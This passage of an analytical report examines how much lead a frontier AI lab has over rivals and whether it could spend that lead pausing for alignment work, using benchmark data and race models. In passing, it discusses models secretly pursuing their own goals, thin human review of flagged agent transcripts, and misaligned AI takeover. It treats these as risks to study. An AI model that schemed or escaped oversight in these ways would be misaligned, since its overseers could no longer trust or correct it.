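- **Claude Mythos 5.** Anthropic did not release it to the public, so outsiders couldn't evaluate it independently, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* notes. Anthropic said it had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.
- **Claude Fable 5.2.** Selected partners had it for some time before its release in November, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*. On release day, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a mathematical proof that it had produced with an unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic didn't say which one.
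- **GPT-6 Cyber.** OpenAI limited it to approved security customers. In testing, PYMNTS reports, it found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

Even a public model's score can understate the capability its maker has. Fable 5 routed some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 for safety reasons. When Artificial Analysis tested it, this happened on about 8 percent of tasks, mostly science questions, and the published score combined the two models' answers.

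Unreleased models can make a lab overestimate its lead. If every lab keeps its models to itself for two months, the gap between labs stays the same. But a lab knows only its own unreleased models, and if it compares them with its rivals' released ones, it will think it is two months further ahead than it is. According to hugobowne's *Epoch AI*, a set of reference notes, Anthropic runs its own version of the ECI with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. That gives Anthropic better measurements than outsiders have, but it still can't test a model that OpenAI hasn't released.

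Another problem is saturation. Once two models score close to 100 percent, a benchmark can't be used to tell which is better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a security test. It also reports 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, where a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize, which runs that test, measured the same model at 62.7 percent in its standard set-up, without the context-management features that OpenAI designed. The difference between the two set-ups is larger than most gaps between labs.

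Different labs also lead in different fields. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives these scores from November:

| Field (benchmark) | Anthropic | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |

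Anthropic's score is for Mythos 5.2 in the science row and Fable 5.2 in the other two. The OpenAI column is out of date, because Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists GPT-6.2 Astra as the newer release. None of these benchmarks directly measures how good a model is at AI research, which is what matters most to a lab deciding where to put its agents.

A lab can also lead by having a model that costs less to run. In September, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied in Artificial Analysis (2026), though Astra scored higher on the ECI. Astra cost about 40 percent as much per task as Fable 5.1. If prices reflect what the models cost to run, OpenAI could get about 2.5 times as much automated research labor from Astra as Fable 5.1's developer could get from its own model on the same budget.

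A higher score may also make little difference to customers. Fable 5.2 tops the Artificial Analysis index, but Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* finds it no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes and recommends it for unusually hard or long tasks. A lab that falls a few points behind might therefore keep most of its customers.

### How a lead shrinks while a lab spends it

A lead can shrink even when the leader works at full speed, because copying a method is usually faster than discovering it. Suppose a lab is six months ahead and accepts three months of delay over the next year. If copying makes its rival 20 percent faster, the rival gains another 2.4 months. The lab ends the year about two and a half weeks ahead instead of the three months it expected.

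The gap between the US and China suggests that copying matters a good deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the US has ten times as much compute as China, which should give it a lead of one to two years. Epoch measured an average lead of seven months. If the estimate is right, Chinese labs have made up at least five months in other ways. Anthropic attributes this to talented researchers, loopholes in export controls and distillation.

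Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A rival can send a leader's model huge numbers of questions and train on the replies, which helps it approach that model, but to surpass it the rival needs its own research. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic strengthened its defenses against distillation with that release. Keeping the model private would protect it better, but the lab would lose the revenue from selling access.

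Rivals also learn from published papers and from each other's staff. A lab can stop publishing, but researchers who leave still know which ideas worked and, perhaps as usefully, which expensive experiments failed. Rivals will pay a lot for this knowledge. According to Astral Codex Ten, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered individual researchers up to $1 billion.

Theft could erase a lead much faster. A rival that stole the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the leader's best model would have it running within days if it had the chips. A lab that plans to use several months of its lead for safety work therefore has to protect its unreleased models during that time. Astral Codex Ten points out that the measures that keep spies out of a data center also help to contain a dangerous AI.

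Rivals can also get more chips. Astral Codex Ten cites an IFP projection that the US would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the US allowed the sales that Nvidia has lobbied for, it would add only about twice as much. A US lab controls little of this, and its lead over Chinese labs could shrink while it was working on safety.

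### Why a lead could widen

Anthropic argues in *2028* that a compute advantage compounds, because more chips let a lab run more experiments and find better algorithms. As AI does more of the research, the leader could get further ahead.

In Gan's model, this feedback widens the gap in points but not the lead in months, as long as the follower has the same compute. The lead in months grows only if the leader has something the follower won't have when it reaches the same level, such as more chips or secret methods.

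Exclusive access to a stronger model could also help for a while. Denar.mk reports that METR found, with considerable uncertainty, that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the pace of its AI progress. Suppose a rival's models speed up its research by only 50 percent. In six months, Anthropic would make what used to be 12 months of progress, and the rival would make nine. The rival would need two more months to cover the difference, so after every six months of capability research, Anthropic could spend two months on safety without reducing its original lead.

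That advantage depends on keeping the models private. Once Anthropic sells a model, its rivals can use it for their own research unless the terms of sale or technical limits stop them. A lab that holds back its best model for safety reasons may therefore extend its research lead while appearing to fall behind in public rankings.

So far there is little sign of any lab pulling far ahead of its rivals. Open-weight models' lag grew by only a month between Epoch's two studies, and the US labs were still overtaking each other in November 2026.

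## How many months of lead would the alignment work need?

Published plans for making powerful AI safe allow from a month or two to ten years for the work. Most of these figures describe how much time a company or government might grant, not how much the work would take. Gan's takeoff model gives one of the few estimates of the time needed, which is about seven and a half months if a lab uses all its compute for safety and safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

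Even a three-month pause would require a lead of about ten months over a rival with equal compute. The lead also has to cover earlier diversions of labor to safety, errors in the lab's estimate of its lead, and some time after the handoff. In September 2026, the top lab was less than two months ahead.

### How much time the plans allow

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks plans by how much political will they need. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. An automated summary of his post gives these times:

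| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under strong international cooperation | 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading AI company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | No stated lead |
| E | Almost nobody | No stated lead |

According to the same summary, Greenblatt puts the risk that AI systems seize control from people at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. Extra time can explain only part of that difference, because under Plan A governments also cooperate and control the pace of takeoff, while under Plan E hardly anyone is trying. Dividing the difference in risk by the difference in months therefore wouldn't give the value of a month. A lab that diverts research labor on its own is following Plan C, or Plan D if its leaders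 won't accept any delay.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario for the ten-year version, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They allow some AI progress during the delay. According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause progress at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

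The scenario lets the pause continue for as long as the problem remains unsolved, so ten years isn't an estimate of what alignment needs either. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, according to a summary of his interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He doesn't expect people to solve it in time.

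Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another safety organization, instead asked what a lab should do if it expected to build human-level AI by 2027 and would accept no more than three months of delay. He suggested close monitoring of the models' reasoning, much better security and several other measures, but he didn't think his list was anywhere near sufficient, and he never claimed that the work would fit into three months. The extra year or two that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes to gain from slower progress is closer to Plan B than to anything one company could do.

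### A plan for a company with a short lead

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen develop Plan C further in an alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*. They call it a very rough draft. It assumes that a responsible company is in front, that its leaders will accept a delay of several months, and that a rival would otherwise overtake it within 1 to 12 months. The company then does the following:

1. It keeps improving its models while it builds up safety methods and puts its agents to work on safety.
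2. It stops raising general capability once its AI is capable enough to automate both AI research and the remaining safety research.
3. During the pause, it works on making that AI trustworthy and better at safety research. This takes up most of the lead.
4. It hands over the management of AI development while it still has some lead left.

The threshold for the pause depends only on capability. A model can be good enough at research to take over the work while secretly pursuing its own goals, and the company needs the pause to check for this and fix any problem it finds. Greenblatt and Larsen would lengthen the pause if such scheming looks likely or if the AI is slow to become trustworthy, and shorten it if a rival is catching up.

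The company keeps part of its lead because the race continues after it hands control to AI systems. Those systems still have to build safe successors, and they must either stay ahead of rivals or find a way to stop them. If the company hands over control just as a rival catches up, the systems will have no time to be careful.

Greenblatt and Larsen concede that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of their own plan. A company with a lead of a few months has to go ahead while the risk is still substantial, because it expects less careful rivals to go ahead anyway. It could use its lead as intended, never fall behind, and still lose control of its AI, so staying ahead is a poor measure of whether the plan has worked.

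They also expect real companies to act less reasonably. A lab might scale past the threshold without stopping, and the handoff would happen by default as people lost track of what the AI was doing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, contains some evidence for this. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. The companies expect AI to run the whole research process without human involvement at some point in 2027 or 2028. People still make the big decisions, such as whether to release a model, so a lab could still choose to pause first.

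### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Gan measures the difficulty against a ceiling on risk that the AI Futures Project proposed, about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per month. Without any new safety knowledge, the final model in Gan's scenario would pose 57 times the risk the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all of the lab's compute on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 months in total.

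The lab can do much of that learning while it develops its models, because its growing compute leaves more chips free for safety. If the lab does only safety research at first and then follows the full-speed path, customers lose least when the safety-only period lasts 7.5 months.

If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum rises to about 34 months. Even a 12-month lead wouldn't be enough, because Gan allows only 30 months for the whole takeoff period, 18 at full speed plus a year of delay. Nobody has measured this productivity. Gan sets it to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that a government cap on each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent, but applies that figure to a pause instead.

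The 7.5-month estimate also depends on the lab not serving customers. If customers keep their usual 45 percent of compute, halving the danger takes 3.7 months instead of 2.9. A three-month pause with customers still served would cut the danger at every later stage by 43 percent. That is a large gain for one quarter's work, but far short of the 57-fold reduction needed to meet the ceiling.

Researchers also disagree about how much AI labor would speed up the work. Greenblatt expects safety research to benefit less than capability research because its results are harder to check. One of his rough rules estimates the safety speedup by raising the acceleration of capability research labor to the power of 0.6, so a 15-fold acceleration would speed up safety research about fivefold. Larsen estimates that capability research labor will be accelerated between 5-fold and 100-fold at the start of the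 pause (an 80 percent interval), which under Greenblatt's rule implies a safety speedup between 2.6-fold and 16-fold. Hobbhahn's minimum scenario has AI compress 100 years of human safety research into less than a year. He offers this as a goal, not a forecast, but anyone who expects it would value a short pause far more than Greenblatt does.

Finally, some steps can't start until others finish. Bowkis and colleagues describe a program, inspired partly by earlier plans from Carlsmith, Joshua Clymer and Jan Leike, in which each generation of agents works out how to align the next. Agents might manage a small step up in capability even if they couldn't manage a large one. But a lab that takes four small steps has to train, test and judge four models in turn, and adding agents doesn't remove that wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar delay in capability research,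 where it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model.

### What a three-month pause buys

Pistillo and colleagues report that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. If all of them worked on safety for three months, they would put in 7,500 agent-years. Anthropic says that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. If that holds for these agents, the total falls to 1,500 agent-years of actual work.

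Neither figure is a good measure of progress, since thousands of agents may try the same idea. A more useful unit is the research-year, meaning what the lab's human safety team would achieve in a year without AI. At the three speedups from the last section, a 13-week pause would produce between eight months and 25 years of such research.

The lab can't spend all 13 weeks on research, though. Suppose it needs four weeks to train the model that will take over, two weeks to test it, and two more for people to examine the evidence and decide. That leaves only five weeks to find the methods that go into the model.

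| Speedup of safety research | Research in 13 weeks | Research in the remaining 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times | 8 months | 3 months |
| 16 times | 4 years | 1.5 years |
| 100 times | 25 years | 9.6 years |

The eight weeks are an assumption, and four weeks of training would be fast for a frontier model. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a lab needs 150 days for its largest training run, which is longer than a three-month pause. A lab that pauses for three months probably has to repair its existing model instead of training a new one. Repairs can be quick if good tests exist. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested had at most 48 hours to work on each failure, though only on small models.

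With five weeks of slack, the lab gets one attempt. If the new model fails its tests, another round of training and testing takes six weeks. The lab would have to either end the pause with a model it doesn't trust or stay paused while the rival gets closer. The agents can keep working while the model trains, but their discoveries will come too late to use in that model.

Doubling the pause from three months to six therefore more than triples the time left for research. Training, testing and review still take eight weeks, which leaves 18. The lab could use 12 of those weeks for two more attempts.

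The calculation may be too pessimistic, because subtracting the eight weeks counts some of the time spent waiting on training runs twice if the estimated speedups already allow for it. It also assumes, optimistically, that people can keep up with the agents' work. At Anthropic's current pace of about 50 transcripts a week, its staff would read 650 during the pause. They could read many more if the company moved people as well as agents, but they still couldn't review 1,500 years of work in two weeks.

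### A lead budget

The pause is only one of four claims on a lead. A lab that wants to finish its safety work before a rival catches up needs:

lead ≥ diversion delay + pause + reserve after handoff + error in estimating the lead

The error in measuring the lead can easily be the largest item in the estimate. Benchmarks can show that a rival is now where the leader was six months ago. But a pause depends on how long the rival needs to reach the leader's current level, which may be much more or much less than six months.

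In Gan's main example, a country that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first it makes 81 percent of its progress by copying the leader, but it has less to copy as the gap closes. A rival with as much compute as the leader closes the same six-month gap in 4.4 months, because chips have multiplied since the leader covered that ground. By the same equations, an equal-compute rival closes a two-month gap in 1.8 months and a 12-month gap in 7.0 months.

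The budget below assumes such a rival. It sets aside one month in case the rival has a better, unreleased model, and one month as a reserve after the handoff. Both figures are guesses. The lab with the two-month lead cuts capability research from 50 to 45 percent of its compute before the pause, and the other two cut it to 40 percent.

| Months | 2-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
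| Lead on benchmarks | 2.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Error: rival catches up faster than the gap suggests | −0.2 | −1.6 | −5.0 |
| Error: rival's unreleased model | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Diversion delay | −0.6 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Reserve after handoff | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Left for a pause** | **none (0.8 short)** | **1.1** | **3.7** |

The diversion delays cover the whole takeoff period, so they are slightly too high for a lab that pauses before the end. Even so, a six-month lead allows barely a month of pause, less than the eight weeks that training, testing and review would take in the earlier example. A three-month pause requires a benchmark lead of ten months. Gan's 7.5 months of pure safety research would require a lead of almost two years, even for a lab that had diverted nothing beforehand. A lead that long is well within the range of Greenblatt's Plan B, in which the US government has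 to secure the time.

A lab would have more time if its rival were weaker. Against the follower in Gan's main example, a six-month lead lasts for 12 months, and the same deductions for hidden models, diversion and reserve leave 8.7 months for a pause. A US lab might have that much time if its only competitor were a foreign lab with far fewer chips. But its nearest competitor is another US lab, which probably has a similar amount of compute.

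A two-month lead is too short for a pause, but just long enough for the small diversion if the lab also gives up the reserve. Skipping the pause loses little. In Gan's learning equation, moving five percentage points of compute to safety for the whole takeoff period delays the lab by 0.6 months and adds as much knowledge as 4.4 months of ordinary safety research. A complete pause of 0.6 months adds only 1.3 months' worth, because safety research gets so much compute at once that most of it adds little.

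Even the small diversion is risky for this lab. Epoch AI's margin of error of about three points on one model's score corresponds to nearly three months of progress, so a measured lead of two months might not be a lead at all. Overestimating the lead is also much worse than underestimating it. A lab that underestimates its lead only pauses for less time than it could have, but one that overestimates it gets overtaken during the pause, when it can't yet trust its own AI and the rival may not intend to stop. The lab can reduce this danger by setting a provisional length for the pause and revising it whenever a rival releases a model.

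### Spending the lead late

Greenblatt and Larsen want the company to save most of its lead for the end because its agents will then be far more useful. Today's best systems complete research tasks that take experts hours to days. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that AI research projects lasting months will be automated around mid-2028. A lab that used up its lead in 2026 would be using it on work that much better agents could do in a fraction of the time two years later.

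The lab would also have stronger models to study, and some dangerous failures may appear only in those.

In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff, so a pause at month 15 would come just before those three months.

The argument also has a political version. In the discussion under *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post about whether to stop the race or make it safer, one commenter describes the view that nobody will agree to a serious pause until AI has frightened the world. On this view, labs should first build systems frightening enough to do this, use them to rally governments, and only then use the lead. The post's author doubts that the US would use its full lead for safety when the time came.

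### Spending some of it early

Safety knowledge protects every later model, so the same research does more good the earlier it happens. The table applies Gan's equations to a three-month pause that moves all capability compute to safety and leaves customers' compute unchanged. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe over the takeoff period is 75 percent.

| Three-month pause | At the start of takeoff | At month 15 |
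|---|---|---|
| Delay at the finish | 1.1 months | 2.6 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 59% | 65% |

The lab loses less time with the early pause because it does the postponed research later, with more chips. The early pause also avoids three months of running a fairly dangerous model while the lab catches up on safety work.

This comparison assumes that safety research is equally productive at both dates, which Greenblatt and Larsen deny. In the same equations, the late pause reduces risk more than the early one if safety research has become at least about 1.5 times as productive by month 15. Under Greenblatt's rule, safety research becomes 2.6 times as fast when the acceleration of capability research labor rises from 3-fold to 15-fold. That is enough to favor waiting if faster research gives proportionally more protection, but it may not be if human review or the length of training runs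 holds the work back.

A lab that waits also can't count on having the same lead later. If it starts the takeoff period six months ahead of a rival with equal compute and both run at full speed, Gan's equations give a lead of only 2.3 months by month 15, because the rival closes the remaining gap faster as it gets more chips. A 12-month lead shrinks to 4.1 months. The budget above uses the lead on the day the pause begins, so a lab that is 12 months ahead today might not have enough lead left for any pause when its agents are most useful.

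Gan finds that the lead also shrinks when nobody is racing. If two countries both stop capability research but keep adding chips, the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months to 5.7 over two years.

Early delay can also leave the lead almost unchanged. Greenblatt and Larsen note that if a rival advances mainly by stealing or copying the leader's work, it slows down when the leader does. In that case, they would consider holding the leader to the rival's own pace from the start. A US lab could use this approach to some extent against a follower that depends on copying, but not against a US rival that does its own research.

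Some of the preparation has to start before the pause. Hobbhahn expects several of the security measures that a lab needs by the time it automates its research to take a few years to develop. Reliable tests for trustworthiness also take time to build, and the agents can't make good use of a pause without them. A lab that leaves this preparation until the pause could use up three months before the alignment work starts.

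Late in takeoff, the lab may also find it much harder to stop. Pistillo and colleagues argue that once AI does most of the research, each further step of automation brings a larger speedup than the one before, so the lab gives up more and more by holding back. Leaders who promise to pause at the threshold would have to keep that promise when pausing means giving up the most capability. If a lab has already moved a tenth of its research compute to safety, it will at least have used some of its lead for safety research, even if its leaders then refuse to stop.

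## What do models of races say a leading lab will do?

Most models of AI races predict that a lab deciding alone will take more risk than the labs would choose together. They differ on whether being ahead makes a lab more careful, the question that matters to a leader deciding whether to use its lead for safety. None of them shows that competition rules out moving a small amount of compute to safety, and Gan's equations imply that even a lab that cares only about its own payoff would gain from doing so.

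### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, its AI has a 40 percent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

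A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. The number e measures enmity, from 0 if a team doesn't care who wins to 1 if it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the follower has to choose a safety level at least Δ below the leader's level, s. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The follower prefers to stay behind as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can get without losing, so in equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its own choice:

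leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, twice its lead. The follower could overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but its AI would then work only 20 percent of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it gets half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake and the leader wins.

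A team gains one unit of score by dropping every precaution. If that would save a lab ten months (an invented figure), the leader in this example is two months ahead. With that lead it can maintain 40 percent of full safety, and it would need a five-month lead to maintain full safety. At an enmity of 1, a two-month lead allows only 20 percent, and full safety requires a ten-month lead.

This is the most direct support in any of the models for the claim that a leader can use its lead to work on safety. The result holds only if the follower knows how dangerous its own shortcuts are, because a rival that thinks its AI is safe anyway will overtake the leader.

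### More rivals and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when it doesn't know even that. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
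| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. With an enmity of 1, the leader has enough of a lead to choose full safety in a quarter of races between two teams, but in only 3 percent of races among five.

Knowing where teams stand in the race also raises the risk, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions. A team without that knowledge has to choose one level of safety for every situation.

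Both results have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than shortcuts, only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With capabilities spread between 0 and 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. It can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own, when enmity is low and shortcuts matter more than capability.

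Later work has mostly reversed the finding that knowing rivals' capabilities raises risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk in the model from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024). The exception is a fiercely competitive race in which cutting corners nearly guarantees a win.

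### Small and large advantages

Jensen and colleagues study a choice closer to a lab's actual one. Each developer buys compute and splits it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

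Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5. A developer that doubles both its safety compute and its performance compute lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by 16 percent, because the added performance creates more risk than the added safety compute removes. If it doubles performance compute, it needs 2.8 times as much safety compute to stay as safe as before.

A developer with slightly cheaper compute than its rival can make the race more dangerous, because it buys more performance and the rival may skimp on safety to keep up. But if the developer's compute is cheap enough, the rival can hardly compete, and the developer can spend freely on safety. The chance of avoiding a disaster then approaches 100 percent.

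A half-price discount on compute may not be enough to improve safety. In one of the paper's examples, where θ is high, giving the more productive developer compute at half price is less safe than giving nobody a discount. OpenAI's cost advantage over Anthropic in September 2026 was similar in size to that discount.

The benefit of a very large advantage also depends on the assumption that the prize is fixed in size. If a better AI model is worth more even without a rival, a dominant leader still has a reason to put compute into performance. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the race model for many parameter values, so the claims are well checked but not proven.

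*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms sharing an industry's resources affects the race. Splitting a fixed pool among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. If there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though building the AI has a negative expected value for them. Giving every firm more resources always brings the AI sooner, but whether that raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the critical number the industry is on. Automated research labor increases every lab's resources, so this model doesn't support a general claim that such labor makes labs safer or more reckless.

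### Waiting for the follower

In the models so far, the teams choose once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and see each other's changes. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, but if it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

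The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that measures how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. The values below assume α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In this example | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, with no lasting restraint |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or restraint |
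| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Restraint, but not a race in which both always go at full speed |

This model comes closest to describing a leader with a visible lead. If the leader chooses restraint, it slows down and lets the follower catch up, and then both advance no faster than the safety threshold allows. The leader gives up its entire lead in exchange for a safer race. If safety is too far behind, the leader never slows down.

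Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader is at the safety threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For each dollar of annual profit, racing is worth 34.5 cents to the leader. Slowing down is worth 34.0 cents if the rival keeps racing after it catches up and, by their equations, 37.0 cents if the rival slows down too. The time unit is arbitrary, so only the comparison matters. Relative to racing, the leader therefore loses 1.5 percent by slowing down if the rival keeps racing and gains 7 percent if the rival also slows down. On these numbers, the leader should slow down if it sees at least a 17 percent chance that the rival will do the same.

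Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a model, it can race in secret and build a lead that its rival can't easily remove after noticing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that restraint breaks down once a firm can build a hidden lead of about 0.3. They suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the labs could help rivals learn of such progress sooner.

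The later model's result contradicts the advice to keep rivals ignorant, because its firms can respond to what they see. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team can reward restraint or punish a rival for secretly speeding up, so teams can use information about each other only to decide when to cut corners. Real labs watch each other's releases and respond within weeks, so the later model is the better guide on this point.

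In the model, however, the safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, whereas a lab that puts thousands of agents on safety is trying to make it rise faster. A higher g lowers both limits in the table, which suggests that this would help. At a constant hazard of 0.45, for example, restraint is impossible if g is 0.5, because the lower limit is 0.5. If g rises to 0.6, the lower limit falls to 0.4 and restraint becomes possible.

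### The racing hurdle

Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a racing lab accepts it. Gan measures this reduction as a cut in cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole takeoff period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and Gan counts a cut of 0.01 as 1 percent.

The labs start level and compete for commercial leadership. Gan's calculation needs four numbers:

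- **N = 3.** This is the number of labs.
- **r = 0.25 percent.** A lab discounts its future payoff by this much for each month it has to wait.
- **κ = 0.075.** This is the strength of the contest. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, so a one-year head start multiplies them by 2.5.
- **π = 0.5.** The prize makes up half of the total value at stake. The labs keep the other half whoever wins, unless there is a catastrophe.

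Let V be the cut in cumulative hazard if every lab accepts one more month of delay. A lab deciding alone reasons as follows:

1. Its own month of delay cuts the hazard by only V/N, because it causes only one Nth of the danger.
2. It loses a fraction r of its payoff by waiting.
3. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. Its chance starts at 1/N and falls by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N), which lowers its expected payoff by a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N.
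4. It accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives the racing hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so none loses ground to the others, and they count the whole reduction in danger. The hurdle is then r, or 0.25 percent a month.

A lab racing against rivals would accept a month's delay only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 74.3 percent or lower. Under a rule that applied to all the labs, they would accept a month's delay that lowered it only to 74.94 percent.

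There are two reasons for the gap between the hurdles. A lab ignores the danger that its research creates for the other labs, and speed helps it win the prize. Removing either one makes a large difference in Gan's scenario:

| | Research share of compute | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it causes | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
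| Speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The two causes multiply each other's effects, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger is three times as willing to take a risk for the prize. Removing the contest while labs still count only a third of the danger closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If labs already count all the danger, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the original gap. Quoting only the 91 percent would misleadingly suggest that competition for the prize explains nearly all the risk.

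The hurdle rises with the number of labs, from 5.0 percent a month with two to 10.6 percent with four. In this version, the total danger at a given research share stays the same as labs join. If each new lab instead adds as much danger as each existing one, each lab may do less research as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan tried, with up to five labs.

### How much of the hurdle is an assumption?

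Nobody has measured the contest strength κ. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then sets κ so that this is each lab's best response when its rivals do the same. Because Gan assumes this level of racing, the model can't be evidence that prizes cause it.

The refit shows this by lowering the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 to 25 percent. A month of delay then removes less danger, so a much weaker contest is enough to keep labs at 50 percent research. The racing hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month, which is about seven times the common rule's hurdle instead of 33 times. In this refit, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap in risk, and removing it second closes 20 percent.

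Under Gan's formula, κ falls from 0.075 to about 0.01. A one-year head start would then multiply a lab's odds by only 1.12, down from 2.5. But a lower chance of catastrophe is no reason for the market for AI to reward speed so much less. If κ stayed at 0.075, the hurdle would still be 8.3 percent, and labs would put more than half of their compute into research.

At a 75 percent risk, errors in κ also matter. Halving it cuts research from 50 to 8 percent of compute and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent. Doubling it raises research to 95 percent, the most the model allows. Estimating κ, or how much commercial success depends on arriving early, would therefore be more useful than refining the model further. Data on labs' revenue and release dates could help with that estimate.

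If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no contest strength fits, because labs would put more than half their compute into research even without a prize. Median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are between 5 and 10 percent, though these aren't for a race at full speed.

### Does a visible lead lower the hurdle?

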